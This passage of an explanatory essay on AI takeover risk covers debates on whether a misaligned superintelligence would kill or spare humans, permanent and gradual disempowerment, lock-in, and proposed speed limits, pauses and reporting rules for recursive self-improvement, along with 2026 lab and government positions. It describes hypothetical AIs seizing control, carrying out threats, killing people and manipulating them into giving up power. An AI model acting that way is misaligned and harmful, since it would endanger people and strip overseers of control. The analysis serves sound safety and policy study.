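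Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50%. He thought the most likely reason was conflict between AIs, because expanding a few days sooner gains AIs as a whole almost nothing but could decide which of them wins. Weak AIs might also kill people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats. Soares expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doubted that there would be long fights over resources. If he is right, the danger from conflict between AIs is smaller, and the argument that AIs would be kind to people because it takes few resources is stronger.

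Soares replied that his post was only about indifferent AIs. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them. People who wanted to preserve nature might similarly redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Another commenter argued that a concern which leads a fairly weak AI to keep people alive might lead it to do something else once it can satisfy that concern perfectly. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a slightly kind AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources. The small amount needed doesn't help real people if the AI wants something slightly different.

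Soares also holds that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it reflects and grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. That may be true of doing it on purpose, but Christiano's argument is about AIs that come to care by accident, because minds tend to have many untidy preferences and people would be an important part of an AI's history. Training on human writing makes this more plausible, though nobody knows whether that care would last through a foom.

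Another participant roughly guessed that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people, and that in two thirds of those cases it would kill everyone, which put the chance of extinction after a takeover at one in three. The same person later cut the 50% to about 20%. Someone can therefore take the danger of a takeover very seriously and still expect most takeovers to leave survivors.

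A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* repeats Yudkowsky's well-known reply to the argument that an AI would spare humanity because doing so would take so little of its resources. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light. For a person with $200 billion, the same fraction is about $90, yet billionaires don't give $90 to everyone who would like it. The essay responds that billionaires face more requests than they could ever grant, whereas there is only one humanity and the AI could easily spare the resources. That answers the objection about how much the AI would give up, but the AI would still have to care about humanity.

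### Surviving without a say

The essay calls a future "permanent disempowerment" if people survive, perhaps in great comfort, but have a tiny share of the universe and no prospect of a larger one. According to the essay, this is a likely result if companies carry on as they are and soon reach AGI. Farm animals suffer because people profit from keeping them in bad conditions, but a mature superintelligence would need nothing from people and so would have no such reason to mistreat them. Running their part of the universe well would take few of its resources. To do that, it would only have to care about people as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could leave alone safely and with little sacrifice.

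A commenter called this a very fragile balance, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and gain real power if it valued them slightly more. Another pointed to how humans have treated indigenous peoples and the species they drove to extinction. A defender of the essay answered that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty. That is fair, but many species disappeared before anyone thought of saving them, and an AI's concern for people would have to take effect before its factories made the Earth uninhabitable. The defender also admitted that a stingy enough AI could let everyone alive today die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

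Permanent disempowerment counts as having humans alongside only in the weakest sense, that people keep a share of the result, and it can follow even a random foom. People who keep a galaxy have real influence over that small part of the universe if they can use it in ways the AI dislikes, but if the AI can overrule them or take the galaxy back, they have only what it permits.

### Losing influence without a takeover

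People could also start with a large share of influence and lose it without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeated them. Votes and consumer choices also matter, but much of their force comes from this dependence, which AI could end.

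The process might begin when a company replaces its staff with cheaper AI and its competitors have to follow or close. Wages then make up less of national income, so what people buy has less effect on what companies produce. Suppose the share of a government's revenue that comes from taxing wages falls from 60% to 5%. A general strike that would once have ruined the government would now do it little harm, and if machines can do the work of police and soldiers, it doesn't need the public's cooperation for that work either. Companies also spend part of their profits lobbying for rules that suit them, which makes it easier to replace more staff. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, and the process doesn't require any AI to lie or disobey.

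One objection is that people would still own the companies and could still vote. AIs that were really on their side could also warn them about the trend and help them agree on a way to stop it. This objection weakens the argument if alignment goes well. But property and voting rights depend on enforcement by courts and officials, and those institutions would also stop needing people. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many are not very accountable to their citizens, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. That suggests people should secure their influence before they lose their economic importance.

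### Making influence last

If people have a 1% chance each year of permanently losing their influence, they have a 37% chance of keeping it for a century and about a one in 23,000 chance of keeping it for a thousand years. If the risk starts at 1% but halves every year, the chance of ever losing it is only about 2%. Human influence therefore has to become more secure over time if it is to last. When an arrangement becomes practically impossible to undo, this is called lock-in.

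AI could make lock-in much easier. A constitution depends on every new generation of judges and soldiers choosing to uphold it, whereas an AI that enforced an agreement could keep its instructions unchanged for as long as someone maintained its hardware. Several copies could also check one another. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, the chance that a majority is corrupted is 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. But checking can't correct an error that all the copies share, such as a badly worded instruction in the original agreement.

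Lock-in would preserve early mistakes just as well. If the people who wrote the agreement didn't believe that digital minds could suffer, it might deny those minds protection forever. One way to avoid this is to fix people's share and their right to change their minds, but not what they do with either. However, people would then also be free to give up their share, and a superintelligence might be very good at persuading them to. The agreement could forbid them to give it up, but the first generation would then be limiting the freedom of every later one.

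People also have to lock in their influence while they still have something to bargain with. Before a foom, AI developers need other people's chips, electricity and permission. Afterwards, any promise made to people would last only as long as the AI was willing to keep it.

### Ways to slow the loop

Slowing self-improvement would give people more time to secure a place in the outcome. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity has little reason to hurry, since starting an intelligence explosion in a thousand years could win it far more of the universe than accepting a small share within ten years. It adds that a world able to enforce such a pause could probably prevent other man-made disasters. The strongest objection is that everyone alive today would miss any cures that superintelligence might bring. The essay recommends cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving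 them later, but a commenter put the odds of its working close to zero, and people who agree would be giving up a great deal by accepting the pause.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several less drastic restrictions. A limit on capability gains per month would directly restrain the acceleration. If capability could rise by at most 5% a month, it would rise by at most 80% a year, however good AI researchers became. Choosing what to measure would be difficult. A 5% gain for a chess program rated 3,000 Elo is 150 points, which would multiply its odds against a fixed opponent by about 2.4. Evaluators would also need regular access to unreleased models, because a laboratory could otherwise exceed the limit in private. If one developer refused the limit and improved by 10% a month while the others improved by 5%, it would be 75% ahead of them after a year and about three times as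 capable after two.

Compulsory pauses at set levels would not slow development until a model reached a threshold. Pachocki has proposed something like this for the whole industry, with the thresholds measured by pretraining loss or the closely related perplexity. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), laboratories would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

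Kaplan replied on 4 December that each lab measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. He also warned that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Models with the same loss can differ widely in capability, as GPT-4o and o3 do, so a useful threshold would have to cover finished models. Kaplan suggests that evaluators inside the companies could do the checking.

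Even with a good threshold, a pause can come too late if models improve in large steps. If the threshold is 100, the present model scores 90 and each round adds 50%, the next model will already score 135 when it is first tested. Developers would have to pause before training it, based on a forecast of its score. A developer that refused to pause would gain as much time on its rivals as they spent waiting.

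Reporting generation times could show how near an explosion is, though it wouldn't slow one. Ord especially wants the figures for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose a laboratory reports rounds of 6 months, then 5.4, then 4.9, each a tenth shorter than the last. If that continued, the tenth round would take about 2.3 months, and infinitely many rounds would fit into five years. Rounds would reach some minimum length before then, but a regulator who saw those three figures would know to ask what it was. Auditors could check the reports against records of when training runs started and finished, though they would have to agree on what counts as a round. If one developer refused to report, the others would lose little by continuing, but the missing figures might be the most important.

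Some kinds of self-improvement could be banned, such as letting an AI design and train its successor with no human involved. But such a ban would still let human involvement shrink almost to nothing. In September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, explain that this means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. A ban on full automation would allow that share to rise to 99%. Inspectors could check whether someone had signed off on each model, but it would be much harder to tell whether that person had understood it. Developers would also be more tempted to break the ban as people became the slowest part of the work.

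Reporting is the easiest of these measures to start, because it works reasonably well even if some developers refuse. The monthly limit would do the most to prevent a foom, but it needs the most agreement about what to measure and who takes part.

### Where developers and governments stood in late 2026

By late 2026, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on the systems they were building. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing development because he thinks a halt is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build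 powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). That is a real setback for a company in a race, but the delay is small compared with the speed of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, they grow by about 30% in six weeks. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy a leading company's good safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects more broadly that this also encourages competitors to race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own practices are still "woefully inadequate". The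 objection is strong because Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

OpenAI said in September that it wanted to build an automated AI researcher and find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called for international standards, with common measurements and an incident-reporting system. The company's public positions that month were in tension. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown just as the company described its progress.

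OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published the same day as Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show their safeguards were good enough before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman want these limits even for an AI with the right goals, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. They therefore reject the idea that people could set the goals well and then step back.

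Altman and Brockman didn't say who would enforce the limits, and The Rupture Brief notes that they named no outside verifier or government overseer. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as their essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the pause followed a series of security incidents, whereas Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay. Both companies have shown that they can pause, but each decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

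The US government mostly relied on the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering making the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Audits would make a speed limit easier to enforce later, but they don't slow AI development by themselves.

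The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, China's account of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out a random foom. But the phrase doesn't specify how much control people must have, so an official could approve a model that nobody understands and still claim to satisfy it.
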